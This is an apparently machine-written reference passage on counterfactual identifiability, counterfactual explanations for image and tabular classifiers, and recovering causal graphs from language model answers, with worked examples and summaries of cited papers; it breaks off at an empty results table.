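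"Almost always" describes the space of possible models, not how often scientists encounter exceptions, because real mechanisms need not come from a smooth distribution. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a similar result using a different definition of rarity, and shows that knowing the order of the variables in time does not help. Under the theorem, data can still settle some particular counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is not a general impossibility result, because assumptions about the mechanisms can supply information that the data lack.

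### What must be assumed for a unique answer

A counterfactual is identifiable if every model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives the same answer. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows that knowing the causal graph and ruling out hidden confounders does not guarantee this. In its example, the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1, and the cause T is 0 or 1. Two models both set Y = U when T = 1. When T = 0, one sets Y = U − 1 and the other sets Y = −U. Both make Y uniform between −1 and 0 when T = 0, so they fit the data equally well. But if we observe T = 1 and Y = 0.8, the first model implies that Y would have been −0.2 under T = 0, and the second implies −0.8.

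For a case with T = 0 and Y = −0.2, the noise is 0.8 in the model with U − 1, so Y would have been 0.8 if T had been 1. In the model with −U, the noise is 0.2, so Y would have been 0.2.

The models differ in how they order the cases. With U − 1, more noise always means a higher Y. With −U, more noise means a lower Y when T = 0 and a higher Y when T = 1. Suppose that Y must rise strictly with the noise whatever the value of T, or fall strictly whatever the value of T. This condition, monotonicity, excludes the model with −U. Everyone then keeps their rank when T changes:

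counterfactual value = F₁⁻¹(F₀(observed value))

F₀ converts a value into its percentile among cases with T = 0, and F₁⁻¹ converts a percentile back into a value among cases with T = 1. The case at −0.2 is at the 80th percentile of its group, so its counterfactual is the 80th percentile of the other group, 0.8. The data determine both functions, so every monotonic model that fits the data gives the same counterfactual.

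Monotonicity also rules out XOR in the coin example, leaving Y = U, because XOR reverses the order of the noise for treated patients. In that example, monotonicity means assuming that the treatment does not help some patients while harming others. The trial cannot confirm this assumption, since XOR fits the results equally well. Support for it has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the drug works.

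Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, prove results for a wider family. In a bijective model, once the causes are fixed, each noise value leads to exactly one outcome and each outcome comes from exactly one noise value. The savings equation in the loan example is a simple case. A learned model does not have to recover the true noise. It can recover a relabelled version,

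learned noise = g(true noise)

as long as g is reversible and the same for every setting of the causes. Abduction then applies the relabelling and prediction undoes it, so the counterfactuals are correct. In the example with −U, the relabelling changes with T, and the counterfactuals go wrong.

They give sufficient conditions for three situations, all with a known graph:

| Situation | What else must hold | Outcomes covered |
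|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounder | The mechanism is monotonic in its noise | Single numbers |
| Hidden confounder, but an instrument is available: a variable independent of the noise that affects the outcome only through its causes | The mechanism is monotonic and smooth, and the instrument has a strong influence and at least as many values as the causes | Single numbers |
| Recorded variables account for all the confounding (the backdoor criterion) | The mechanism is bijective and smooth, and the recorded variables shift the noise distribution enough | Single numbers or lists of numbers |

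In their test on video streaming, monotonicity has a physical basis. They estimated what download speed a viewer would have had if the player had requested a different video quality. The noise is the capacity of the slowest network link, and more capacity means a faster download at every quality. A simulator supplied the true counterfactuals. They compared their method with a standard one, which assumes that the chosen quality does not affect the speed. Their squared error was 4.1% of the standard method's when the player had chosen some qualities at random, 10.0% with an instrument and 10.4% with the backdoor criterion.

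### Why this does not carry over to images

The rank rule only works for outcomes that can be ordered from low to high, and images have no such order. An image's noise also consists of many numbers, which a generator can mix without changing the overall distribution.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove this with a rotation. Suppose a digit's noise is two independent, normally distributed numbers, one for slant and one for the width of its loops. Plotted together, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A second generator could leave the noise unchanged for thin digits but rotate it a quarter turn for thick ones, so that the number for slant sets the loop width. Its thin and thick digits would vary exactly as the real ones do. But if a user thickened a strongly slanted digit with ordinary loops, the second generator would produce an upright digit with very wide loops.

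This false counterfactual would pass the tests of composition, effectiveness and reversibility. Rasal and colleagues assume no hidden confounders and invertible mechanisms for their diffusion models, but the rotated generator also satisfies both assumptions. Their scores are therefore evidence about editing quality but don't show whether the counterfactuals are unique.

In the backdoor case, recorded variables can rule out such rotations. For instance, if the noise distribution differs between hospitals, a rotation that preserves one hospital's distribution will usually change another's. But if the noise is independent of all the recorded variables, they cannot rule out the rotation.

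### Choosing the least costly map

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, propose a substitute for rank. Many maps turn the noise distribution into the distribution of images with given causes. Optimal transport selects the one that moves the noise the least, measured by average squared distance. Under certain conditions there is exactly one such map, a result known as Brenier's theorem, and it is monotonic in a sense that applies to lists of numbers:

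(f(u₁) − f(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

Here u₁ and u₂ are any two noise values and the dot is the inner product, so the angle between the change in noise and the resulting change in outcome is never more than 90°. Rotating the noise by 180° violates the inequality, but rotating it by 45° satisfies it, so uniqueness comes from the least-cost requirement and not from the inequality alone. The "dynamic" version gradually transforms the noise into the image along a flow, which a neural network can learn.

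The proof requires the noise to be independent of the causes and to have as many dimensions as the image. Both distributions must also have positive, bounded densities on bounded convex regions. Even then, the map is unique only once a noise distribution has been chosen. The main theorem uses noise that is uniform on a cube. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution is usually unknown and that the choice affects the counterfactuals. When the outcome is a single number, the choice does not matter, because ranks stay the same.

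The method's counterfactual is unique, but it is correct only if the real mechanism behaves like the least-cost map, and there is no obvious reason why ageing or disease should.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also conclude that the step from an original outcome to its counterfactual preserves order in the same sense, which they consider important for fairness. This does not seem to hold in general. Suppose noise (a, b) produces the outcome (2a − b, b − a) under one cause and (a, 10b) under another. Both maps are least-cost, but two cases whose original outcomes differ by (−0.4, 0.1) have counterfactuals that differ by (−0.3, −2). The inner product of these differences is 0.12 − 0.2 = −0.08, which is negative, so the order is not preserved even though the counterfactuals are still unique.

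One test of the method uses ellipses, where the true counterfactuals are known. The noise sets an ellipse's two radii, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is a point on the ellipse. Given one point, the model has to predict where it would be at every other angle. With randomised angles, the average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier flow model. An ordinary flow without optimal transport had an error of 2.30%, so most of the improvement came without the method's guarantee.

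De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had no true counterfactuals for 192 × 192 pixel chest X-rays, so they used a classifier to measure effectiveness. After edits to patients' recorded race, the classifier's score for race differed from its score on real images by 0.05 percentage points with the new method and 8.64 with an earlier model. For age, the new method did worse than the earlier model under every type of edit. The researchers warn that such scores are not evidence of causal validity and that optimal transport is still hard to scale up.

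### A wrong graph, a hidden confounder or a wrong mechanism

A counterfactual can be wrong for three different reasons, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

| Error | More observations | Experiments | Bounds or sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong graph | Rule out some graphs | Can settle which way an arrow runs | Give the range of answers over the remaining graphs |
| Hidden confounder | Make the wrong answer more precise | Remove the confounding by randomising the cause | Give the range over plausible strengths of confounding |
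| Wrong mechanism, right graph | Rarely help | Settle average effects, but seldom individual cases | Give the range over mechanisms that fit |

If income and savings are normally distributed, an equation that predicts savings from income fits no better than one that predicts income from savings, however many customers the bank has. Raising some customers' incomes at random and recording their savings would show whether income affects savings.

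Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of confounding in which some people have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people develop a symptom, hypertension, and doctors usually treat that symptom with a certain drug. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. If the records include neither resistance nor hypertension, adding a million more would still give the misleading 74% and 32%. A randomised trial would give the correct averages, and so would records that included hypertension, since resistance affects who gets the drug only through that symptom.

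Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, found only five deep generators that can deal with hidden confounders. Four of them can be used only if we know which variables the confounder affects, and the fifth works only with one particular graph for images.

In the coin example, the mechanism is wrong. A trial shows how many patients recover in each group, but no one can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Treating the patient later can substitute for that observation only if the noise has stayed the same. A researcher can rerun a trained classifier on an altered input, so the only uncertainty is whether that input shows what would really have happened.

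### When a range is enough

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman argue that exact identifiability is often too strong a demand, because a small error may be tolerable. An explanation may also need only a range or a yes-or-no answer.

In the drug example, 290 of 1,000 people take the drug, and 215 of them survive. Of the 710 who don't, 227 survive and 483 die. Would the drug have saved those 483?

The records alone show only that between 215 and 925 people would have survived if everyone had taken the drug. The lower limit is the 215 treated survivors, and the upper limit adds all 710 untreated people. Sensitivity analysis narrows such a range by adding an assumption and varying its strength. If doctors are confident that no more than one in ten of the untreated would have survived on the drug, the upper limit falls to 215 + 71 = 286. If they put the maximum at one in five instead, the upper limit is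 357.

A trial narrows the range without that assumption. It would show that 250 people survive if everyone takes the drug. Since 215 of them are the treated survivors, only 35 of the untreated could survive with it, so the drug would have saved at most 35 of the 483 who died, or about 7%. In the full model, the true figure is about 2%. If a family asks whether the lack of treatment caused a death, "very probably not" is a sound answer, even though the trial doesn't determine the exact probability.

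When a treatment has a large effect, a trial may be enough by itself. Suppose 90% of patients recover with a treatment and 20% without it. Then at least 70% of patients would recover only if treated, and at most 80%, since the other 20% would recover anyway. Because 80% of untreated patients do not recover, the probability that such a patient would have recovered with treatment is at least 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%. In the coin example, the same calculation gives a range from 0 to 1, so the data do not narrow the probability at all.

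The refused loan applicant's case requires even less precision. At an income of 5, the bank grants the loan if savings exceed 2.5. If the plausible mechanisms put this applicant's savings between 2.6 and 3.4, the bank would grant the loan under all of them. If the range started at 2.3, the bank would refuse under some of them, and the answer would remain uncertain.

When a mechanism is too complex for such arithmetic, researchers can test whether models that fit the data equally well give different counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman train a second model to fit as well as the first but give counterfactuals as different as possible. Poinsot and colleagues describe a similar method, NeuralID, which trains one model to maximise the answer and another to minimise it. If the two answers match, the method treats the counterfactual as identifiable.

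Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman tested their method on the brightness equation for handwritten digits, which is monotonic. As the theory predicts, the second model fit the data worse as soon as they made its counterfactuals differ from the first model's. They then tested a mechanism with two noise variables and two outcomes. There, the fit did not clearly worsen until the squared difference between the two models' counterfactuals was about as large as the average squared change caused by the intervention. An error that large would make most individual explanations useless.

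These searches can miss models whose answers differ more, so the true range may be wider than the one they find. They also assume that the causal graph is correct, so even a narrow range can be wrong if an arrow is missing or points the wrong way.

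## Can generated counterfactuals explain an image or tabular classifier?

Rerunning a classifier on an altered input shows directly whether its output changes. Choosing the altered input and establishing exactly how it differs from the original both require care.

### The nearest input with a different decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations explain automated decisions by telling people what would have produced a different one. In its example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to understand how the model works internally.

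Later researchers usually write the search for such an explanation as

minimise distance(x′, x), subject to f(x′) = y*

Here x is the original input, f is the classifier and y* is the desired output. The search needs no causal graph of the world because it assumes each feature can change while the others stay the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes what the model's output depends on, which may not match reality.

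In the earlier loan example, the bank lends if income + 2 × savings exceeds 10, and the applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 2.5. The nearest input that gets the loan, by straight-line distance, is just beyond income 4.2 and savings 2.9. If distance is instead the sum of the two changes, the nearest is just beyond income 4 and savings 3. Both answers correctly describe the bank's rule. But if the applicant's income rose to 4.2, their savings would rise only to 2.6, giving a score of 9.4, and the bank would refuse again.

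Searches on real data can give stranger results. Yang, Alva and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Counterfactual Synthesizer for Interpretation*, describe a 22-year-old high-school graduate whom a classifier expects to earn no more than $50,000. A standard algorithm changes the prediction by making this person self-employed with a doctorate, but still 22. With images, the nearest input that changes the prediction may differ from the original only by pixel changes too faint to notice.

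Researchers can keep counterfactuals realistic by searching over a generative model's latent variables instead of the raw features, so that each candidate resembles the training data. This works less well for rare groups. When Yang and colleagues trained a basic generator on census records, it produced reasonable records for married people but not for widowed people, so they changed the training to include more cases from rare groups.

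A nearest input is also fragile, because it lies just across the decision boundary. In *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) note that retraining the classifier may undo the result, and that two almost identical applicants may get different advice. Their method learns several typical cases for each outcome and generates a path from the applicant to each of them. Points further along a path are less close to the applicant and more typical of accepted cases. Every path to a given outcome ends at one of the same few cases, so the advice is stable but less specific to the individual.

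Jiang and colleagues leave causal constraints to future work, so a realistic case may still be unattainable for a particular applicant. Many customers may have an income of 4.2 and savings of 2.9, but this applicant would need to save more of their income to become one of them.

Even a correct counterfactual may apply to only one person. Savings just above 3 would get this applicant the loan, but someone with an income of 3 and the same savings would score only about 9. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual explanation and places nearly all existing methods in one of them, which covers changes that are enough to alter the decision in the case at hand. It also proves that no method can at once always return an answer, include only values that differ from the person's own, and guarantee that those values change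 the decision whatever the other features are.

### The average effect of a concept

An auditor may want to know whether a classifier relies on a concept, such as hair colour, across all its inputs. Counting how often the concept appears with each output can mislead. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dataset in which bicycles often appear with cars. A classifier may recognise bicycles without using the cars, but many explanation methods would still cite the cars.

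They define the causal concept effect as the average change in the classifier's output when someone sets the concept from outside:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

E is an average over images, f(X) is the classifier's output, and c and c′ are two values of the concept. Each image comes from its concepts and its own noise. The intervention changes one concept and leaves the others unchanged.

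To test the measure, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring each bar did not change the network's predictions, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. Comparing the network's average outputs for green and red bars would wrongly suggest that it uses colour. If the two kinds of bar are equally common and the network outputs 1 for vertical and 0 for horizontal, the averages are 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones, a difference of 0.8.

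An earlier method called TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then counts the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. Goyal and colleagues suspect the correlation between colour and class inflated colour's TCAV score. TCAV also counts a tiny rise the same as a large one, so it can give a high score to a concept that never changes a decision.

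A short program can recolour a bar, but replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a female doctor in the same pose and clothes requires a generator. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the classifier's own training images, along with their class and concept labels. They decoded each random set of latent values twice, once with each value of the concept. They ran the classifier on both images and averaged the differences in its output over many pairs.

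The accuracy of this estimate depends on the generator. If bicycles and cars usually appear together, the autoencoder may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle, and the measured effect of bicycles will include the classifier's response to cars. Goyal and colleagues report that their estimates approximated the true effects on datasets where they could intervene directly. They offer no guarantee for ordinary photographs, because the learned process only approximates the one that produced the images.

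Even a correct average can hide strong effects on individual images. If grey hair raises a classifier's score by 0.3 for half of all faces and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the causal concept effect is zero, although the classifier responds to hair colour in every image. Holding the other concepts fixed also leaves out any effect that passes through them, such as the effect of income through savings in the loan example.

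### Factors without names

Goyal's method requires someone to choose a concept and label it in every training image. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues remove this requirement by having a generator learn its own factors. They train the generator to produce inputs that resemble the data and to give a few of its factors a large influence on the classifier's output. The method works with any classifier that provides class probabilities and a gradient, which describes how small changes to the input change the output.

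Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the method with a classifier that identifies colours. The generator might learn one factor for colour and another for shape. Changing the colour factor changes the classifier's output, but changing the shape factor does not, so a user can see which kind of variation affects the output.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call a factor causal because changing it in the generator changes the statistics of the classifier's output. This is a real intervention, but only on the generator and classifier together. It does not show that the factor corresponds to a single real-world property or causes anything in the world.

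Suppose a generator trained on the bank's records learns one factor that raises income and savings together. Changing this factor would alter the decisions of a bank that counts savings and also of a bank that considers only income, so an auditor could not use an explanation based on it to determine whether a bank counts savings. The factor also has no name until someone interprets the generated examples, and another person might interpret them differently.

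### Keeping the causal laws and changing the noise

Every counterfactual so far in this reference that uses a causal graph is interventional, meaning it keeps the noise from the original case and overrides the equation of the variable being changed. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps every equation and changes the noise, usually as little as possible. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalised this approach for structural causal models.

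An interventional counterfactual that raises the loan applicant's savings from 2.5 to 3 treats the increase as a gift, which, as before, is not quite enough to get the loan.

A backtracking counterfactual looks for an earlier difference that would have led to savings of 3. The applicant could have earned more, saved more of the same income, or both. Income has no causes in this model, so its noise is simply the income itself. If changes to both kinds of noise count equally, the task is to

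minimise (change in income)² + (change in savings noise)²

subject to 0.5 × change in income + change in savings noise = 0.5

The solution raises income by 0.2 to 4.2 and the savings noise by 0.4 to 0.9. Savings are then 2.1 + 0.9 = 3, and the score is 4.2 + 6 = 10.2, so the bank grants the loan.

The two counterfactuals give opposite decisions because one describes the applicant after someone gives them money, and the other describes a slightly different applicant who came to have savings of 3 in the ordinary way. Refusal is correct in the first case and the loan in the second. The second answer also depends on how a change in income is weighed against a change in saving habits, which the user has to decide because the data can't determine it.

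In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to causal generators with a learned function for each variable. They infer the noise u from the original case, then search for the nearest new noise u′ that produces the requested value:

minimise the sum of wᵢ × (u′ᵢ − uᵢ)² over all variables

The weights w set the penalty for changing each noise value. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the learned functions with linear approximations and solves the simpler problem exactly. It typically converges within about five rounds, though the researchers ran 30 to be safe. The algorithm then runs the original functions on the resulting noise values to produce the new attributes and image. A second version samples many possible counterfactuals instead of returning only the nearest.

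Kladny and colleagues tested the method on the handwritten digits whose thickness affects their brightness. When they requested a brighter digit, backtracking also thickened the strokes, while the interventional method left them thin, a combination rare in the data. When they requested a thicker digit, the two methods gave matching results, because thickness has no causes in the graph. When they reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness, the backtracking result for a thicker digit changed and depended on how they measured distance.

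They also used photographs from CelebA at 128 × 128 pixels, with a graph of age, gender, beard and baldness. To add a beard to an elderly woman's photograph, the method changed her gender and kept her age the same. Baldness then increased, because the graph has arrows from age and gender to baldness. The result describes what usually accompanies a beard in this dataset, given the assumed graph.

In a larger test, the researchers generated 500 counterfactuals with each method. Lower scores are better, and the first two columns give average absolute changes.

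| Method | Change in attributes | Change in noise | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest attributes, no causal graph | 0.879 | 1.080 | 0.984 |
| Nearest image in a generator's hidden numbers | 0.720 | 0.887 | 0.153 |
| Interventional | 0.345 | 0.314 | 0.374 |
| Backtracking, wrong graph | 0.545 | 0.400 | 0.311 |
| Backtracking, assumed graph | 0.451 | 0.310 | 0.301 |

Backtracking scored best only on change in noise, which is close to what it minimises, and it beat the interventional method by only 0.004. With squared changes, the gap was larger (0.498 against 0.674), but using the wrong graph instead of the assumed one gave almost the same score, 0.504. The researchers computed the noise with their own trained functions because the true functions for faces are unknown. The scores therefore show that the search works as designed, but they are weak evidence that its counterfactuals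 are right.

These results concern beards and baldness, not the decisions of a separate classifier. Kladny and colleagues say their method aims to explain the true variables. If the requested change is to a classifier's output and the model contains only that output and the image, the method becomes Wachter's search over the generator's latent variables.

### The probability that a change is enough

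*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines a causal model of concepts with a separate classifier. When someone changes a concept, the causal model computes the effect on the other concepts. A generator then redraws the image to match, and the classifier processes the new image.

Their measure is the probability of sufficiency. For one image, it is

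P(output would be y′ under do(C = c′), given this image and its output y)

For example, the measure could be the probability that a classifier would label a face old if the person's hair were grey, given that it now labels the face young. The researchers average this probability over a group's images. Unlike the causal concept effect, the measure counts only changes large enough to alter the decision.

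They tested the framework on two CelebA classifiers, one for youth and one for attractiveness, both over 80% accurate. They learned the causal graphs mainly from the data. A language model chose the direction of the arrows, and some constraints were set by hand. The generator was StarGAN, an adversarial network that edits labelled attributes of a photograph.

| Change to faces that the classifier labels young | Probability that the label becomes old |
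|---|---|
| Grey hair added | 0.318 |
| Glasses added | 0.002 |
| Makeup removed | 0.000 |
| Person made old | 0.972 |

Grey hair had a much stronger effect for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). This difference could give an auditor reason to investigate the classifier for bias.

One woman's photograph shows how the causal model affects the result. The classifier still labelled her young when the generator only aged her face, but labelled her old when it also added grey hair, glasses or both. The probability that making her old would change the label was therefore the probability that ageing would also give her grey hair or glasses. This was 0.121 under one fully specified causal model, and ranged from 0.121 to 0.138 across all mechanisms that fit the data and the graph. It would be zero if the concepts did not affect one another.

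Among young women without makeup whom the other classifier labelled unattractive, adding makeup changed the label with probability 0.410 under the causal model and 0.353 when the concepts were treated as independent. The causal graph has arrows from makeup to the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, so the causal version changed those too.

These ranges are narrow, but they cover only uncertainty about the mechanisms. They depend on the assumptions that the graph is correct and that StarGAN changes only the intended concepts.

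### One opaque model explaining another

Suppose a generator adds glasses to a face and the classifier's label changes from young to old. The classifier may have responded to the glasses, or to another change the generator made, such as blurring the skin or altering the hair. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that such methods explain one black-box model with another. They argue that a counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about images, or artefacts of the search, and that users can struggle to tell which.

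Bjøru and colleagues describe how this could happen in their experiment. Their dataset labels each person as young or not young, so the generator learned only two ages. If it redraws someone who is nearly old while keeping the label "young", it may make them look younger. If this changes the classifier's decision, the explanation would wrongly attribute the change to the concept the researchers had meant to edit. They also acknowledge that the images with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to a man's change of label in one of their examples.

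One of their results is hard to interpret for this reason. Adding stubble to young women whom the classifier labelled unattractive changed the label to attractive with probability 0.139. We can't tell from this probability alone whether the classifier responded to the stubble or to other changes the generator may have made, such as smoother skin or different lighting.

The objection concerns which difference between the two images changed the classifier's output. The output for the generated image is not in doubt, since anyone can check it by running the classifier again. Researchers can narrow down the cause with a control in which the generator redraws each image with all its concepts unchanged. If 12% of the labels changed in this control, a figure of 13.9% after adding stubble would be weak evidence that the stubble itself changed labels.

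This control would miss errors that occur only with a particular edit, such as badly drawn grey hair. Researchers could detect those by measuring other properties of the image before and after the edit, or by using cases where they can make the change directly, as Goyal and colleagues did with the coloured bars. A more realistic generator may produce fewer artefacts, but the remaining ones may be harder for a person to see.

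### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by building counterfactual scans from the pixels of existing ones. They start with images that the classifier labels diseased and run a program called ReX, which replaces parts of each image with a fixed value, usually zero, and records whether the label stays the same. ReX then extracts an approximately minimal set of pixels sufficient to keep the label. In the version that performed best, removing these pixels from the original image also changes the label.

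To explain why the classifier labels another scan healthy, the method finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and retrieves the brightness or colour values of its important pixels. It then selects a small rectangle in the healthy scan, by default where the important pixels lie in the diseased one. It moves each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the closest retrieved value, until the label changes or the image differs too much from the original. If the label has not changed, it tries a larger rectangle. Once an edit succeeds, it smooths the edges. The method needs no additional training and uses no randomness.

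The researchers tested this on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin lesion photographs, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. The test included wrongly labelled images because an auditor would not know the true labels in advance. An edit counted as successful if it changed the classifier's label and stayed within a set distance of the original image. The best version succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin images within a looser limit of 0.48.

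At small distances from the original image, this method outperformed a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model. On the brain scans, the adversarial network usually changed the label, but each image it generated was farther from its original, in raw pixel distance, than 99% of pairs of different scans are from each other. Its images were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that it had learned one standard transformation. On the skin images, both the adversarial network and the diffusion model succeeded more often than this method when the researchers allowed larger changes.

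This comparison favours a method designed to make small local edits, while the generators were designed to produce realistic diseased images, which may require larger changes. A small edit helps auditing because it identifies a region where a limited change is enough to alter the decision. It does not show what the patient's scan would have looked like with a tumour, which Kelly and colleagues say is not their aim. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

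The pixels that ReX identifies as important depend on the value it uses to cover the rest of the image, and a scan with large parts set to zero is unlike any real scan. The algorithm sorts the retrieved values and discards their arrangement, so it copies a tumour's range of brightness but not its shape. If a rectangle with those values changes the label, the classifier is sensitive to that patch, but it may use different evidence in ordinary scans. The available edits depend on the variety of diseased scans in the reference set.

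### Choosing between the methods

The methods answer different questions, so a good result from one cannot replace another.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest input (Wachter and colleagues) | A change to this input that alters the decision | Whether that change could happen in the world |
| Causal concept effect (Goyal and colleagues) | How much a concept changes the output on average | Effects that differ between cases and cancel out |
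| Latent factors (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | Which learned variations influence the output | Whether a factor is one real property or a cause in the world |
| Deep backtracking (Kladny and colleagues) | What else would have differed under the assumed causal laws | How a separate classifier makes its decisions |
| Probability of sufficiency (Bjøru and colleagues) | How often a change and its effects alter the decision | Whether the graph and the generator are correct |
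| Transferred pixel values (Kelly and colleagues) | A small local edit that alters the decision | What the disease would have looked like in this patient |

Suppose a hospital suspects that its cancer classifier relies on the skin markers that staff place before a mammogram. It could use a generator to remove the markers from many images and estimate their average effect on the classifier's score. To check the generator, it could also edit only the marker pixels by hand in a sample of images. Neither test needs a causal model of cancer, because the question is only about the classifier. The hospital would need such a model to estimate how a patient's scan would have looked without the disease, and the classifier's output could not confirm that estimate.

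## Can a causal graph be recovered from a language model's behaviour?

Changing one symptom in a patient's description and asking a language model for a new diagnosis shows whether that symptom affects the diagnosis, but not how several symptoms combine. Light sensitivity might count towards a migraine diagnosis directly, or only by changing how the model interprets a headache. A causal graph would distinguish these routes, if researchers could recover one from the model's answers.

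### Two graphs of one diagnosis

Researchers who use concept graphs to explain language models usually start from a graph of how the text came about:

concepts → text → prediction

A migraine makes light painful, the patient writes about it, and the model makes a diagnosis from the text. An expert typically supplies the graph in advance. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to recover a different graph, which describes how the model gets from the text to its answer:

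text → concepts → prediction

The two graphs can have different arrows between the same concepts. Influenza causes both fever and fatigue, so in the first graph neither symptom has to affect the other. But a model may treat fatigue as evidence of influenza only when the text also mentions fever, and the second graph would then have an arrow from fever to fatigue.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used only the model's answers. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) instead learned a concept graph from internal features of the language model GPT-2 Medium.

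### Building the graph from the model's answers

The method has four phases. In the first, the model classifies every text, and its answers replace the correct labels. Wrong diagnoses stay in the data because the method aims to explain the model rather than the disease.

In the second, the model receives small batches of texts, with equal numbers from each predicted class, and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. For each concept, it then labels each text with the set of classes that the concept supports in that text. With migraine, sinusitis and influenza as the classes, there are 2³ = 8 possible labels. The label {migraine, sinusitis} means the symptom is present and fits both diseases. The empty set means the symptom is absent, and the full set means it is present but doesn't help to choose between the diseases. The researchers drop concepts that rarely help and keep at most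 five.

The third phase produces more data because the original texts cover few of the possible combinations of labels. The model edits each text in a chain of steps, each aimed at one concept, and a test filters out failed edits.

In the fourth phase, the researchers run a causal discovery algorithm on the labels and predictions for the accepted texts. The algorithm comes from Forré and Mooij's *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (2018). It checks which variables remain statistically related once others are known, then searches for the graph that best matches that pattern. If fever helps to predict the diagnosis but adds nothing once the label for fatigue is known, the graph needs no direct arrow from fever to the diagnosis. The algorithm allows loops and hidden common causes. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also specify in advance that no arrow leaves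 the prediction and that the text can affect the prediction only through the concepts.

### One edit and its test

Take the text "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". The procedure selects the concept of light sensitivity and picks a disease at random, here migraine. The model has labelled light sensitivity as fitting migraine, so the edit must weaken that link; otherwise, it would have had to create the link. The model proposes "I feel a strong headache since this morning".

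The model then labels the new text, which must pass two checks. The label for light sensitivity must no longer include migraine, and the labels for no more than one or two other concepts, depending on the setting, may have changed. If headache previously fitted only migraine and now fits all three diseases, that counts as one change, which the second check allows. If a text fails, the model gets up to five more attempts, with feedback on what went wrong. The next edit starts from the accepted text. Eleven rounds through five concepts can produce up to 55 new descriptions from one patient description.

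The new text in this example also adds the time the headache began. Neither check will detect this addition unless the list includes a concept for timing, even though a sudden onset could well affect a diagnosis.

A worked example in the researchers' prompt has a more obvious side effect. The task is to add a headache to a description of fatigue and nausea, and the sample answer adds a throbbing headache "that worsens with light exposure". This also introduces light sensitivity, but the accompanying explanation treats the headache as the only change. The test would accept the answer because the researchers allow one or two extra changes for natural links between symptoms. If the language model copies this pattern, headaches and light sensitivity will appear together in the new data partly because of the prompt, and the discovery algorithm could draw an arrow between them as a result.

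Rejecting edits can also create false links. Suppose a text contains neither fever nor congestion, and an edit aimed at headache accidentally adds each one independently half the time. If the test allows one extra change, it rejects every text that gains both. In the accepted texts, fever and congestion never occur together, as if one prevented the other. Forré and Mooij assume that the data contain no such selection. Real chains start from many texts, so the distortion may be smaller, but Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do not measure it.

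### How the graphs performed

The researchers applied the method to Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b on three tasks. In the first, the models diagnosed 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions from LIBERTy, a benchmark of texts generated from a known causal graph. In the second, they judged whether 2,096 film reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they chose the better of two responses to a question from Reddit. The third task needed a separate graph for each question, because the qualities of a good answer about nutrition have little to do with those of a good answer about programming. This gave 48 graphs for Gemini, 18 for Qwen and 10 for gpt-OSS.

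The researchers had no true graph to compare against, so they tested what they call predictive fidelity. They fitted a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict the language model's answer from its direct causes in the graph, which are the concepts with arrows pointing directly to it. They then repeated this with every set of concepts that left out at least one direct cause.

| Task | Model | Accuracy with direct causes | Average accuracy with other sets | How often direct causes ranked in the top three |
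|---|---|---|---|---|
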